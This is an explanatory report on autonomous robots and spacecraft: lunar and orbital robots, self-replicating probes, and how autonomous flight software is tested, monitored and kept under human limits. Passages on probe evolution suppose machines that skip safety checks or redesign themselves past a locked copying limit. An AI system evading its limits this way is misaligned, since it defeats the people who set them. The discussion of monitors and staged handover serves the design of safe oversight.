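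- A Russian humanoid is on the research programme of the station's 75th expedition, according to Jin (2026), in *Космонавты испытают робота-аватара и лазеры на МКС*. It will follow the crew's commands in an "avatar" mode.

NASA also plans to launch Fly Foundational Robots, a commercial arm on a satellite in low Earth orbit, in late 2027. The arm will pick up and move a small box containing a gamma-ray sensor, as a step towards swapping instruments in orbit. Robotics 24/7's *Motiv Space Systems, PickNik Robotics collaborate on software* reports that the arm will do some tasks on its own and others under ground supervision. If the arm works, it will provide better evidence of autonomous handling in space than the station robots can in their first year.

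### Robots for the Moon

*NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon* (Paul, 2026) describes the Dexterous Robotics Team at Johnson Space Center. The team's leader, Shaun Azimi, makes a more modest claim than the headline, saying that the team is trying to make human exploration safer and more sustainable, not to replace explorers. The team's best-known humanoid, Valkyrie, dates from 2013. A photograph in *Reliable Robots* (Grimm, 2026) shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag, apparently operated by a man with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers.

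NASA Spinoff reported in January 2026 that NASA was not developing any new humanoids, though it had helped fund Apptronik's Apollo, a humanoid that works in car factories. The Moon base plans that NASA announced in May 2026 include specialised machines, namely rovers and drones, to survey the south pole, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A Moon base, Moon buggies, hopping rovers* (2026).

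Elon Musk told investors on 4 August 2026 that SpaceX would build factories on the Moon with the help of robots (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). The factories would make solar panels and radiators for AI satellites, and an electromagnetic launcher would fire the finished satellites into space. Musk gave no details of the robots, but Wall presumes he meant Optimus, the humanoid made by his car company, Tesla.

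Tesla's Optimus robots are not ready for this work. In October 2026 Tesla announced that its factory in Fremont, California, had built the first production-quality units. *Elon Musk quiere fabricar un millón de robots Optimus al año* (Parolari, 2026) reports that Musk wants to make 20,000 a week but expects to need at least another year to reach that rate. The robots still lack their final hand design, and Tesla accepts that their AI must improve a lot before they can work by themselves in everyday situations. It is setting up an "academy" where robots will practise tasks to produce training data.

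Musk has said that robot hands are difficult because they must be soft enough to pick up delicate objects and tough enough for constant use, with sensors that survive all that contact. Lunar dust, which is sharp and gets into everything, would make this worse. In December 2026 he told Tesla's shareholders to expect a "very useful robot", made at scale, in roughly the last quarter of 2027.

### Remote control and distance

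People on Earth could control a repair robot on the Moon, as they did the Lunokhod rovers, but the same robot would be nearly useless farther away. Suppose a repair takes 200 small movements of two seconds each. The table shows how long the repair would take if an operator had to see the result of each movement before sending the next command, and how long if the robot could make 20 movements by itself between checks. It assumes uninterrupted contact.

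| Place | Check every movement | Check every 20 movements |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 15 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Mars | 20 hours to 6 days | 1 to 7½ hours |
| Neptune | 69 days | 3½ days |
| Proxima Centauri | 1,700 years | 85 years |

Modest autonomy would therefore be enough for repairs in most of the solar system, provided the repair is not urgent. People on Earth could decide which bolt to turn, and the robot would find it, fit a wrench and turn it without help. At another star, the robot would have to make those decisions as well as carry out the work.

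This also means that a remote-controlled factory on the Moon would provide little evidence about whether the robots' software could run a factory on Mars, though it would show that their joints and hands could survive dust and cold.

### Making parts in space

Repair robots need parts. Astronauts on the space station have 3D-printed plastic parts since 2014, and a metal printer followed in 2024. A printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, so the station can get a new tool much sooner than a cargo ship could deliver one. These tests show that printing works in weightlessness, but all the raw material came from Earth, and the crew were there to fix the printer.

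Ono and colleagues also point out that a structure built in space does not have to fit inside a rocket or survive the shaking of launch, so it can be larger and lighter. NASA's OSAM-2 mission would have tested this by printing beams ten metres long from a free-flying spacecraft, but NASA cancelled it before launch. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, plans to harden composite materials and assemble large structures in orbit under its NOM4D programme.

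Making things in space saves little mass if all the raw material comes from Earth. Local resource use would instead supply water, metals or gases from the destination. Researchers have focused most on extracting water and splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, but they have also worked on extracting aluminium and the semiconductors for solar cells from lunar soil.

The best demonstration so far is MOXIE, an instrument on Perseverance that made oxygen from the carbon dioxide in Martian air. It produced 122 grams between 2021 and 2023, at up to 12 grams an hour. A rocket to lift a crew of four off Mars would need about 25 tonnes of oxygen, which would take MOXIE more than 200 years at that rate. A much larger version could make enough in time, but people or robots would have to keep it running.

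### Ellery's short list of materials

A starship between the stars has no local material to use, so it has to carry everything it will need. Ellery's onboard workshop would work from about ten raw materials, which he thinks could supply every system on a robotic spacecraft, from its engine to its radio. His list comes from work on materials that people could extract on the Moon. It includes:

| Use | Materials |
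|---|---|
| Structure | Iron, aluminium |
| Cutting tools and hard surfaces | Alumina |
| Wiring | Aluminium, nickel, kovar (an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt) |
| Parts that get very hot | Tungsten, alumina |
| Motors and magnets | Silicon steel, ferrite, permalloy (an alloy of nickel and iron) |
| Lenses and mirrors | Silica glass, polished aluminium or nickel |
| Insulation | Glass fibre, ceramics, silicone plastics |
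| Electronics | Vacuum tubes made from kovar, nickel, tungsten and silica glass |

Ellery chose materials with several uses. Alumina, or aluminium oxide, is hard enough for drills and withstands great heat. An electric current in molten salt can also remove its oxygen, leaving aluminium more than 99 per cent pure, which the ship could use for beams, cables or radiators.

Like spares that fit anywhere, raw materials save the ship from carrying a spare for each position, because a block of aluminium can become whichever part fails next. Metal and glass also last much longer in storage than electronics and seals. In the 500-year example, enough material for 70 average parts would cover the likely failures, although some of those parts would need more of a scarce material than others.

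The ship's workshop would print most of the parts. Ellery estimates that cutting a part from a solid block wastes about 90 per cent of the material, while printing wastes almost none. His group has been building a motor from printed parts, except for the windings, which are copper tape. He cares about motors because lathes, milling machines and printers are all arrangements of motors that move a tool. He thinks a workshop that could make motors, sensors and control electronics could make any other manufacturing machine.

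The last row of the table is the weak point. Ellery's list replaces modern chips, which need some of the most complex factories on Earth, with vacuum tubes, the glass devices computers used before transistors. Perseverance's RAD750 processor has about 10 million transistors. If a one-gram tube could replace each transistor, an equivalent computer would weigh ten tonnes. Nvidia's B200 has 208 billion transistors, so its equivalent would weigh 208,000 tonnes.

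The ship could therefore make its own beams, motors and simple controls, but probably not the computer that plans the repairs. The ship would have to bring enough spare chips for the whole journey and protect them from radiation, or carry a chip factory that nobody knows how to make small enough. Ellery nevertheless calls it "a small step" from a ship that can repair itself to one that can copy itself.

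## Probes that copy themselves

A workshop that could make every part of a spacecraft could, in principle, make a second spacecraft. A self-replicating probe, or von Neumann probe, would copy itself using material it found at its destination, then send the copies to other places to do the same. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that Arbib was the first to suggest this in the scientific literature, in 1974.

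Going from self-repair to self-copying is a bigger step than Ellery's phrase "small step" suggests. A ship that repairs itself can take refined metal from a storeroom and replace a few parts a year, while a probe that copies itself has to extract metal from rock and make every part, including those that never fail.

### Von Neumann's scheme

An old objection holds that no machine can copy itself. It would need a description of itself, and since that description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. The mathematician John von Neumann found a way round this in the late 1940s. His machine has four parts:

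- a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies
- a copier, which duplicates any description
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a description of the constructor, copier and controller, but not of itself.

The machine copies itself in three steps:

1. The constructor follows the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
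2. The copier duplicates the description symbol by symbol, without acting on it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The machine has to both follow the description as instructions and copy it. If it only followed the description, its offspring would have no description and could build nothing, and if it only copied it, there would be no offspring. Because the copier treats the description as plain marks, the description doesn't have to describe itself. Living cells use DNA in much the same way, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

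Von Neumann proved that a machine can copy itself in an imaginary world made of a grid of squares, each of which can be in any of 29 states. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest example as a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares that holds the machine's description of itself.

Von Neumann also imagined a physical machine that copies itself by picking the parts it needs from a sea of spares. How hard this is depends on the parts. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, gives the trivial example of a robot that copies itself just by plugging a fuse into another robot that is otherwise finished.

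### From spare parts to raw rock

The NASA study proposed four tests of increasing difficulty. A robot would assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts, then also make other useful products, then work from metal bars and sheets, and finally from raw soil. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein found that existing self-copying hardware still relied on prefabricated parts, as in the easiest test.

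To pass the hardest one, a probe would have to:

- dig up ore or collect gas
- refine it into pure metals, glass, plastics and chemicals
- shape these into parts
- make computer chips, which need extremely pure materials and very precise tools
- assemble everything and test it
- generate enough power for all of this.

Closure is the share of its own mass, or of its own parts, that a system can make. Freitas and Gilbreath cite studies that put it at 90 to 96 per cent for certain space factories. Engineers sometimes call the rest "vitamin parts". They include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. If a system has closure C, the most machinery it can build is:

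total mass = imported mass / (1 − C)

At 90 per cent closure, a factory can make 90 per cent of its own mass, so a tonne of imported parts is enough for 10 tonnes of machinery. At 99 per cent, it is enough for 100 tonnes. Once the imported parts run out, growth stops until more arrive. A factory on the Moon could get them from Earth. An interstellar probe would need complete closure, or would have to carry all the parts that its descendants could not make.

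The last few per cent of closure are hard to reach partly because some elements are rare. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that a factory using the 84 elements in their estimate for American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram it built. One designed around 18 elements would need only 45. Either could reach 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that lunar and asteroid material together allow full closure if designers choose simplicity over sophistication.

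Each extra machine also adds its own parts to the list of things the system must make. If making each part requires, on average, r parts that the system could not already make, the list grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − r). It doubles when r is 0.5 and grows tenfold when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends. Chips are the worst case, since a chip factory contains lasers, vacuum chambers, purifiers and many chips.

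### Three designs

| | NASA study's lunar factory | Freitas's probe | Borgue and Hein's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it copies itself | The Moon | A small moon of a giant planet at another star | Asteroids |
| Starting mass | 100 tonnes | 443 tonnes landed | 70 kg, plus 23 kg of parts for each copy |
| Power | About 1.7 MW | 412 MW, rising to 5,000 MW | 18 square metres of solar panels |
| Time per copy | One working year | 1,000 years | Not estimated |
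| Closure | Complete in principle, though 90 to 95 per cent may be cheaper | Complete | About 70 per cent |

The lunar factory would begin as a "seed" that unfolded into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around it and bring back soil for processing. After ten working years, simple doubling would give 512 factories. If all the existing factories worked together on each new one, there would be 12,367, with a total output of more than a million tonnes a year. The study counts two calendar years for each working year, which suits a solar-powered factory on the Moon, where it is dark half the time.

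The team chose the one-year copying time as a working assumption, and production setbacks could make it much longer. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) examines production equipment that nominally makes 24.5 tonnes a year. If its printers ran at a fifth of the planned speed, worked 40 per cent of the time instead of 70, and had a fifth of their output rejected, it would make 2.24 tonnes a year. The same slowdown would lengthen the factory's doubling time from one year to 11.

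Freitas's probe is based on the Daedalus starship, but would stop at its destination instead of flying past. It would weigh 10.7 million tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel, and take about 50 years to reach Barnard's star. The seed it landed there would spend 500 years growing into a 346,000-tonne factory, which would need another 500 years to build and fuel one new probe. Without the growth phase, the seed would take 390,000 years to do this. The factory would have to process about 60 billion tonnes of rock, two-thirds of it to get enough molybdenum, so using more common metals would greatly reduce that amount.

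The need to make computer chips nearly made the design unworkable. Freitas estimated that a kilogram of robots could make ordinary parts about 1,600 times as fast as it could make chips. At that rate, the seed would have needed some 700 tonnes of chip-making robots, more than its entire mass. He proposed having some of the robots make only more robots for 267 years, then converting them to make chips. This works only if both kinds of robot are built from much the same modules, which seems implausible for the machines in a modern chip factory.

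Borgue and Hein avoid the problem by sending the chips from Earth, along with sensors, radios, solar cells and wiring. Their probe would scoop up metal from asteroids, mix it into a clay and print its own structure, antennas and mechanical parts. The metal-clay printer weighs 5 kilograms and uses 50 W, whereas one that uses a laser would weigh over 100 kilograms and use 1 kW.

Each copy would save only about 2 kilograms of launch mass, because it would still use 23 kilograms of parts from Earth, and an ordinary probe without the mining and printing equipment would weigh 25 kilograms. Borgue and Hein estimate that copying would become cheaper than launching ordinary probes after about 17 copies, or after seven if closure rose to 75 per cent. This counts only launch costs, and the copying probe would probably cost more to develop. In 2020 they thought such a probe could fly within ten years.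 They named AI, printing in near-weightlessness and asteroid mining as the main obstacles, and AI has since improved far more than the other two.

### Filling the Galaxy

If each probe makes two copies, generation g has 2^g probes. To have one for each of 100 billion stars, roughly the number in the Milky Way, g must be at least:

log(10¹¹) / log(2) ≈ 36.5

Generation 37 would therefore be large enough. At Freitas's 1,000 years per copy, all the copying would take only 37,000 years.

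The probes could not reach the stars that quickly. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light would take a million years. To cross it in 37 generations, the probes would have to travel 2,700 light-years on each flight, which would take 27,000 years. They would spend 96 per cent of their time travelling.

If the probes made shorter flights and copied themselves at every star along the way, about every five light-years, they would take 20,000 generations and 21 million years to cross the Galaxy, and would spend most of that time copying. Their number would not keep doubling, because only probes at the edge of the explored region would find new stars. But even 21 million years is a tiny part of the Galaxy's age of more than 10 billion years.

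Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes the physicist Frank Tipler's 1980 paper, "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist". Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would build self-copying probes, that nothing would stop them from spreading, and that they would be here by now. Since people see none, he concluded that no such civilisation exists. He estimated that the probes would take about 200 million years to fill the Galaxy, according to *Cosmological thinking* (2010).

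Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that unchecked copying could turn the whole mass of the Galaxy into probes within two million years. They thought any species clever enough to build such a machine would see the danger and refrain. Their reply works only if every civilisation refrains, since a single exception is enough for Tipler's argument. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) offers a different objection, that probes might face the same limits on their spread as living species.

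Tipler's argument also depends on how thoroughly people have searched the solar system. In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) notes that NASA's Dawn spacecraft found no sign of a probe at Vesta or Ceres, the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt. But our spacecraft have never visited most of the solar system's small bodies, and a quiet, suitcase-sized probe would be easy to miss.

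*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) extends the puzzle to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that launching probes to every galaxy within reach would take about six hours of the Sun's total energy output. That is a small amount for a civilisation that can collect all of a star's light, but it equals some 75 billion years of the world's present electricity generation. Collecting it might mean taking a planet apart, and the builders would already need self-copying machines to do that.

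The estimate also assumes that the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this by noting that a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Even so, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light would take a 35-tonne fission rocket. Their upper limit for the copying machine is 500 tonnes, based on Freitas's design. Launch energy rises in proportion to mass, so a 500-tonne machine would increase the energy needed from six hours of sunlight to about 11,000 years of it.

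### Keeping the description intact

Freitas's probe would carry a description about nine trillion bits long, in six memory stores. Three would stay near the factory and three would go into vaults on the far side of the moon. Before launching a new probe, the factory would compare at least three of the stores and write the agreed version into six blank ones.

Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong before the factory copies it. A single store would then contain about 9,000 errors. If the errors were independent, a majority vote among three stores would leave an average of 0.00003 errors per copy, or about 2.7 million errors among 100 billion probes across the Galaxy. With five stores, the expected total would fall to about 0.01.

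*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) suggests that a checksum test of each probe's description could also prevent any mutated probe from starting. Two neighbouring probes could also compare their descriptions by radio, though this would not reveal an error they had both inherited.

None of these checks prevents hardware from getting worse. A worn machine tool makes slightly inaccurate parts for the next machine tool, which makes worse ones, even though every bit of the description is correct. Kowald models this with a simple rule in which the working quality of generation n is:

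S(n) = qⁿ

With q = 0.95, each generation's quality is 5 per cent lower than the last. Copying slows as quality falls, and stops after 45 generations, when quality reaches 10 per cent of the original. If the stars are five light-years apart, the probes never get beyond 225 light-years.

That limit depends on the short flights. With flights of 2,700 light-years, the probes could cross the Galaxy in 37 generations, before quality fell too far. Each probe would then have to survive for 27,000 years in space. Kowald also accepts that above a certain accuracy, errors stop accumulating and settle at a steady level, as they do in living cells. A factory could measure its parts against something that does not wear, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom. He expects builders to skip this extra accuracy because they would care mainly about nearby stars, but his argument, like Sagan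 and Newman's reply, works only if this is true of every civilisation.

Error correction also preserves mistakes that were in the rules from the start. If the builders tell the probe not to mine a world with life, but give it a detector that recognises only life like Earth's, every descendant will inherit that flaw even if all five stored copies of the rules match. Whoever authorises the first launch therefore chooses the rules for all later generations, unless the probes can accept corrections. Probes that accept corrections could also be sent bad ones, whether by mistake or on purpose.

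### Selection among probes

Natural selection requires copies that differ, differences that pass to the next generation, and some versions that spread faster than others. Freitas thought random errors would produce little evolution. He estimated that, at the mutation rate of living genes, significant change would take a million generations, or a billion years, about 100 times as long as exploring the Galaxy. If probes met and combined their descriptions, such change might take only one to ten million years.

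But a single change that disabled a probe's limit on copying could be enough to make it dangerous. Selection could also favour probes that spend less time on checks. If a probe skipped 100 years of checks at each stop, its descendants would cross the Galaxy two million years sooner than those of a probe that took 1,050 years per star. They would reach new stars first and use the best material, as long as the missing checks did not ruin the copies.

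Strict copying would make such changes very rare, but a useful probe can't copy itself too strictly. Hein and Baxter think the main challenge for its AI would be to adapt the design to whatever each planetary system contains. A checksum can't distinguish a good redesign from a bad one, since both change the description. Engineers could lock the rules and let the rest change, but a redesign might still defeat a locked rule. For example, a limit of ten copies would fail if the software didn't count a slightly different model as a copy.

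A shortage of parts would be a more dependable limit. Borgue and Hein's probe could not multiply out of control, whatever happened to its software, because it would run out of chips from Earth. A probe with complete closure, meaning it could make all of its own parts, would not have that limit.

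## Testing an autonomous spacecraft before it is trusted

A hidden fault can end an ordinary mission, and a self-copying probe could pass a software mistake to all its descendants. Engineers look for faults before launch through verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits the mission's needs. Both are harder for autonomous software than for a fixed sequence of commands.

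A fixed sequence runs the same commands in the same order every time, so engineers can rehearse it before they send it. Autonomous software chooses its commands to suit the conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the battery is low or a motor is warm, have 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. Testing them all at one hour each would take about 120 years, and a 21st condition would double that. The order of events can matter too, and ten events can happen in more than 3.6 million orders.

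Testers can still learn a lot from a few cases. For 20 on-off conditions, eight well-chosen tests can cover every combination of any two conditions. They would find a fault that appears whenever the battery is low and a motor is cold, but might miss one that appears only when the radio is also on. Ono and colleagues say that engineers already accept incomplete testing for rover navigation, which they test on typical and extreme cases because they can't try every combination of settings.

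### The fault that froze Remote Agent

Remote Agent, the AI program that ran Deep Space 1 for parts of several days in May 1999, had a fault that testing missed. Test equipment was scarce. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic set-ups, which included a flight computer and spare flight hardware. They therefore ran most tests on simpler simulators, starting from the expected mission and varying the goals and the timing of faults. The team found and fixed 100 to 200 bugs this way in 18 months, according to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues).

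The mission's managers also wanted a reliable way to stop the program. It communicated with the rest of the spacecraft only through a separate piece of software, which could cut it off on a single command from either controllers or the craft's own fault protection.

Remote Agent took control at 11:04 am, California time, on Monday 17 May. By 7 am on Tuesday it had met about 70 per cent of the experiment's objectives, but then controllers noticed that it had not carried out a command. The executive, the part that turns the plan into commands, had frozen. The spacecraft and the rest of Remote Agent were healthy.

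Two tasks in the executive were waiting for each other. The first task kept a count of signals from the second, so that it would not go to sleep if a new one had arrived. The freeze happened in four steps:

1. The first task checked the count, found no new signal and prepared to sleep until the next one.
2. Before it fell asleep, the second task sent a signal.
3. The first task went to sleep anyway, because it had already made its check.
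4. The second task waited for a reply, which the first would send only after waking up.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They can prevent it by making the check and the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system tests, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a fault strikes at random and T hours of testing produce no failures, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is about:

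3 / T

For 300 hours, that is one failure every 100 hours. A fault that common would have an 18 per cent chance of occurring in the 20 hours Remote Agent ran. Flight conditions also differed from test conditions, and small differences can change the timing of tasks.

The team collected what information they could from the frozen program, then ended the run. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the fault and could write a fix. The mission's managers decided not to send it, because nobody had tested it enough and the freeze was very unlikely to happen again. Instead, the team designed a six-hour run for Friday, which met the remaining objectives. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* describes how the program dealt with simulated faults, including a thruster that appeared to be stuck off.

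This recovery was possible because Deep Space 1 could survive without Remote Agent and people had time to study the problem. The same freeze during a landing would probably have destroyed the craft.

### Model checking

Two years before the flight, a method called model checking had found almost the same fault in another part of the executive. Havelund's group wrote a simplified model of that part and analysed it with a program called SPIN. The method works like this:

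1. Describe the software as a set of states and the possible steps between them.
2. Write a rule that must always hold. For example, if the camera switches off unexpectedly, any task that depends on it must eventually stop.
3. From the starting state, try every possible step, then every step that could follow, until no new states appear.
4. If any path breaks the rule, print that path so that programmers can see what went wrong.

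An ordinary test follows only one path through the program, and testers usually can't control which one. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. A model checker covers them all, and saves work by recognising when different orders lead to the same state. The model checker SPIN typically examined between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 20 seconds or less.

It found five errors, four of which depended on timing. In one, a task that watched for problems could go to sleep just as a new problem appeared. The programmers later wrote new code with the same weakness, and nobody model-checked it before the flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that their 1997 project was meant to evaluate the method, so checking everything was not their job, and they lacked the resources to do it.

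On the weekend after the freeze, two groups tried to find the fault without being told where it was. The first picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code. The second built a model from those lines and used a model checker to find the deadlock by Sunday morning. The test was not completely blind, because members of both groups recognised the pattern from 1997, but it showed that the method could have caught the fault before launch if someone had applied it to the new code.

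Model checking takes a lot of skilled work. The 1997 team spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Such a model can't reveal an error in a detail it leaves out. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, adds that someone has to write the rules, which may be wrong. Spacecraft software also deals with geometry, energy and several kinds of time, which are hard to represent in a model. For most of the autonomous software that has flown, engineers relied mainly on testing and on human review of the design and code.

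Those methods miss some faults. Chien cites 0.1 remaining faults per 1,000 lines of code for the space shuttle's software, which NASA checked very thoroughly, and 1.4 in a broad survey of other software. Perseverance's onboard planner has about 56,000 lines, so at these rates it would have about 6 to 78 faults.

### Testing Perseverance's planner

The onboard planner's engineers kept it simple partly so that they could check it. For example, the planner never revisits a choice, which limits how long it can take to build a timetable. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that the team proved the planner always finishes by showing that each part of the calculation does a limited amount of work. The team replaced an open-ended search for heating times with a table. They also rejected a way to make the planner respond faster, because the gain did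 not justify the extra code and testing.

The main test campaign began in October 2021 and used four set-ups:

- a light simulator that ran only the planner's own code
- a workstation that ran all the rover's flight software at eight times normal speed
- a test bench with a real flight computer
- a working twin of the rover on Earth, with real motors, instruments and a battery.

The engineers completed 182 test cases, most of them on the workstation, and reported 59 problems. Perseverance had already carried out about 500 Martian days of plans, which the engineers converted for the planner. Because they had these, they dropped a series of randomised simulations they had intended to run. Reich and Chien say those simulations would have been critical if the rover had used the planner from landing. A craft bound for an unexplored world would have no such record to test against.

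*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operations team at first hoped to simulate every way a day on Mars could turn out. They settled for simulating the most likely one and relying on the rover's other protections if something went wrong. Their working rules made this reasonable. For example, most cameras run only in daylight, and people never let the planner choose between a day of driving and a day of drilling.

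Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes how the team then gave the planner control in stages:

1. In July and November 2022, it ran plans on the Earth twin, including a drive.
2. Between May and July 2023, it had three trials on Mars. The first lasted about 30 minutes and used dummy activities that moved nothing. The second added sleep, heating and communication sessions. In the third, the planner ran the rover for a whole day of real work.
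3. In August 2023, staff held a full rehearsal with the twin, planning each day from the results of the one before.
4. In October 2023, regular use began. The planner could change when activities started but not their order.
5. By May 2024, it could also reorder activities and add optional ones.

More than 150 people attended training sessions covering over ten hours of material. The training had to explain that the planner usually starts an activity as early as allowed, because experienced operators might expect the rover to pick the time that saves the most energy. For about six months, the team also had a special role for someone who knew the planner's behaviour well.

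People could still override some automatic rules about which instruments may operate together, and could return to fixed timetables. They agreed beforehand on reasons to do so, such as planning shifts that remained too long or odd heating behaviour. They never switched on several of the planner's features because their benefit did not justify the testing. By early 2025 they had not needed to return to fixed timetables during normal operations, although they still used them after a safe mode and during software updates.

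Waldram lists six cases in which activities failed on Mars. Three came from flaws in heating data prepared on Earth, one from a ground tool, one from the planner itself, and one from both the heating data and the planner. Testing only the onboard code would have missed most of these causes. The same would be true of a more autonomous craft if people supplied its maps, models or limits.

### Software that learns or changes

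These methods suit a planner that follows explicit rules. A neural network is harder to test because engineers often can't specify exactly what it should do. They can require the battery to stay above 40 per cent, but they can't write a precise rule for recognising a plume from patterns of pixels, so they test the network on pictures that people have labelled. If it classifies 1,000 pictures without an error, the 3 / T rule suggests that it makes fewer than three errors per thousand, but this estimate applies only to pictures of the same kind.

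Cooper (2026), in *Should we trust AI in the search for alien life?*, reports on research suggesting that AI can be fooled repeatedly into mistaking non-living things for life. The opposite mistake is overlooking life that differs from Earth's. A high score on familiar examples doesn't rule out either mistake.

If a spacecraft's software learns in flight, earlier test results no longer apply, because they cover only the version that engineers tested. Retraining a network to recognise one kind of feature, for example, can make it worse at recognising another. Even a small correction to ordinary software carries some risk, which is why Deep Space 1's managers did not send the fix for Remote Agent.

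### A monitor with a veto

Engineers don't have to prove that a complex planner is always right if a simpler program, called a monitor, can block its dangerous commands. The monitor checks each command against a few safety rules. If a command would break one, the monitor rejects it and hands control to a basic backup.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still save the craft. Suppose a lander is descending at speed v, its engines can slow it at a rate a, and the backup takes a time t to respond. The monitor must take over before the height falls to:

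v² / 2a + vt

A spacecraft travelling at 50 metres a second needs 275 metres to stop if it takes half a second to respond and then decelerates at 5 metres a second squared. The monitor needs only a few numbers to calculate this distance, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the planner.

But a monitor needs reliable information. One that used the Schiaparelli lander's impossible height reading would have made the same error as the lander's main software. It would need its own sensor, or at least a rule that rejects impossible heights. A monitor also needs a safe alternative to any action it vetoes. A rover can stop, but a spacecraft that cancels its braking burn at Neptune will fly past the planet.

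Earth Observing-1, the satellite that used an onboard planner for more than a decade, had several layers of protection. Its engineers studied over 80 ways wrong commands could harm it. They could then enforce the resulting rules in the operating procedures, the planner, the program that carried out the plan, the basic flight software and the hardware. Chien thinks this worked very well. However, the layers were not fully independent. The engineers generated some of the later checks automatically from the planner's specifications, so a mistake in those specifications could have passed through both the planner and those checks.

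### Limits and stress tests

People can also limit what the software is allowed to do. For example, they check Perseverance's arm movements before the rover makes them. Limits reduce the number of cases to test and the possible damage. But a limit can also block something the mission needs, as one did when NEAR shut down its engine.

Engineers can look for failures before launch with adaptive stress testing, in which a search program runs a simulated mission many times. The program varies conditions such as wind, sensor errors and the timing of faults, and keeps the changes that bring the spacecraft closer to failure. This can find a rare failure much sooner than random trials, which would need about a million runs to produce a one-in-a-million event once.

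The search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. The team behind the first Hakuto-R Moon lander had not properly simulated the ground on its approach, so a better search of the same simulations might still have missed the software error that the crater rim triggered. Large test campaigns also produce more results than engineers can read. Ono and colleagues suggest using AI to create scenarios and analyse the results, but engineers would then have to check that AI too.

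### Checking changes on board

The adaptive spacecraft that Ono and colleagues propose would keep changing after launch, so they argue that validation has to be continuous. They also say that software updates need thorough validation, backup hardware and a way to return to the old version. On a craft far from Earth, much of this would have to happen on board. It might work as follows:

1. Keep the old version in protected memory.
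2. Run the new version on recorded data and compare its choices with the old version's.
3. Let the new version make decisions during live operations without carrying them out.
4. Give it control of a task that is easy to undo, with a monitor watching.
5. Restore the old version automatically if the new one breaks a rule or stops responding.

Each step has a weakness. Recorded data cover only situations that the craft has met. A disagreement between the versions doesn't show which is right, since the update may have been meant to change that choice. Restoring the old software can't recover fuel that the new version wasted. The monitor and the software that restores the old version should therefore stay outside the part that the craft can change.

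Ono and colleagues think some missions can test new abilities as they go. This suits a rover, which has months to try them, but not a flyby, which has to work the first time.

### The sceptics' case

Some writers doubt that any of this is enough for AI to run a mission alone. Tremper made this case in Science News in July 2026 and, in a version for younger readers, *AI ... in space!* (2026), called AI too finicky and prone to mistakes to run a whole ship. In *Space tech*, Camp (2026) argues that AI models are very good at analysing large amounts of data but struggle with unprecedented events, which are common in space, and that one mistake can lead to the loss of a spacecraft or a crew. Camp wants AI to do the heavy calculation while human experts make the final decisions.

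Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, is more optimistic, but writes about large groups of satellites orbiting the Earth, which are becoming hard for people to manage. An operator can usually contact such a satellite quickly, and losing one does not end the service.

Flight results support parts of both views. With Perseverance's planner, software has taken over real decisions on an expensive mission without constant trouble. But the planner works within limits that people set, on a planet they know well, and the rover can stop and wait if the planner fails. Its record therefore doesn't resolve the objection about unprecedented events. Remote Agent encountered one when events occurred in an order its testers had not foreseen, and people had to solve the problem.

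The sceptics' remedy works when people have time to decide, but a human decision would arrive too late for a lander in the last few minutes of its descent or a probe at another star. Planners of those missions must choose between software that nobody can fully test and a simpler plan that may achieve less.

### Testing for decades of operation

The length of the flight is the hardest condition to reproduce. Workstation tests of Perseverance's planner ran at eight times normal speed, and at that rate a simulation of a 50-year flight would take more than six years. Faster computers can shorten software tests, but not tests of seals, bearings and batteries. Engineers can speed up some kinds of ageing with heat, but a hot test may cause failures that would never happen in the cold of deep space, or miss others that would.

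Some software faults also take years to appear. NASA lost contact with Deep Impact's main spacecraft in August 2013, more than eight years after launch. The likely cause was a clock that counted tenths of a second from the start of 2000 and reached its maximum value after 13.6 years. Testers could have found this in an afternoon by setting the clock forward, but only if they had thought to try it.

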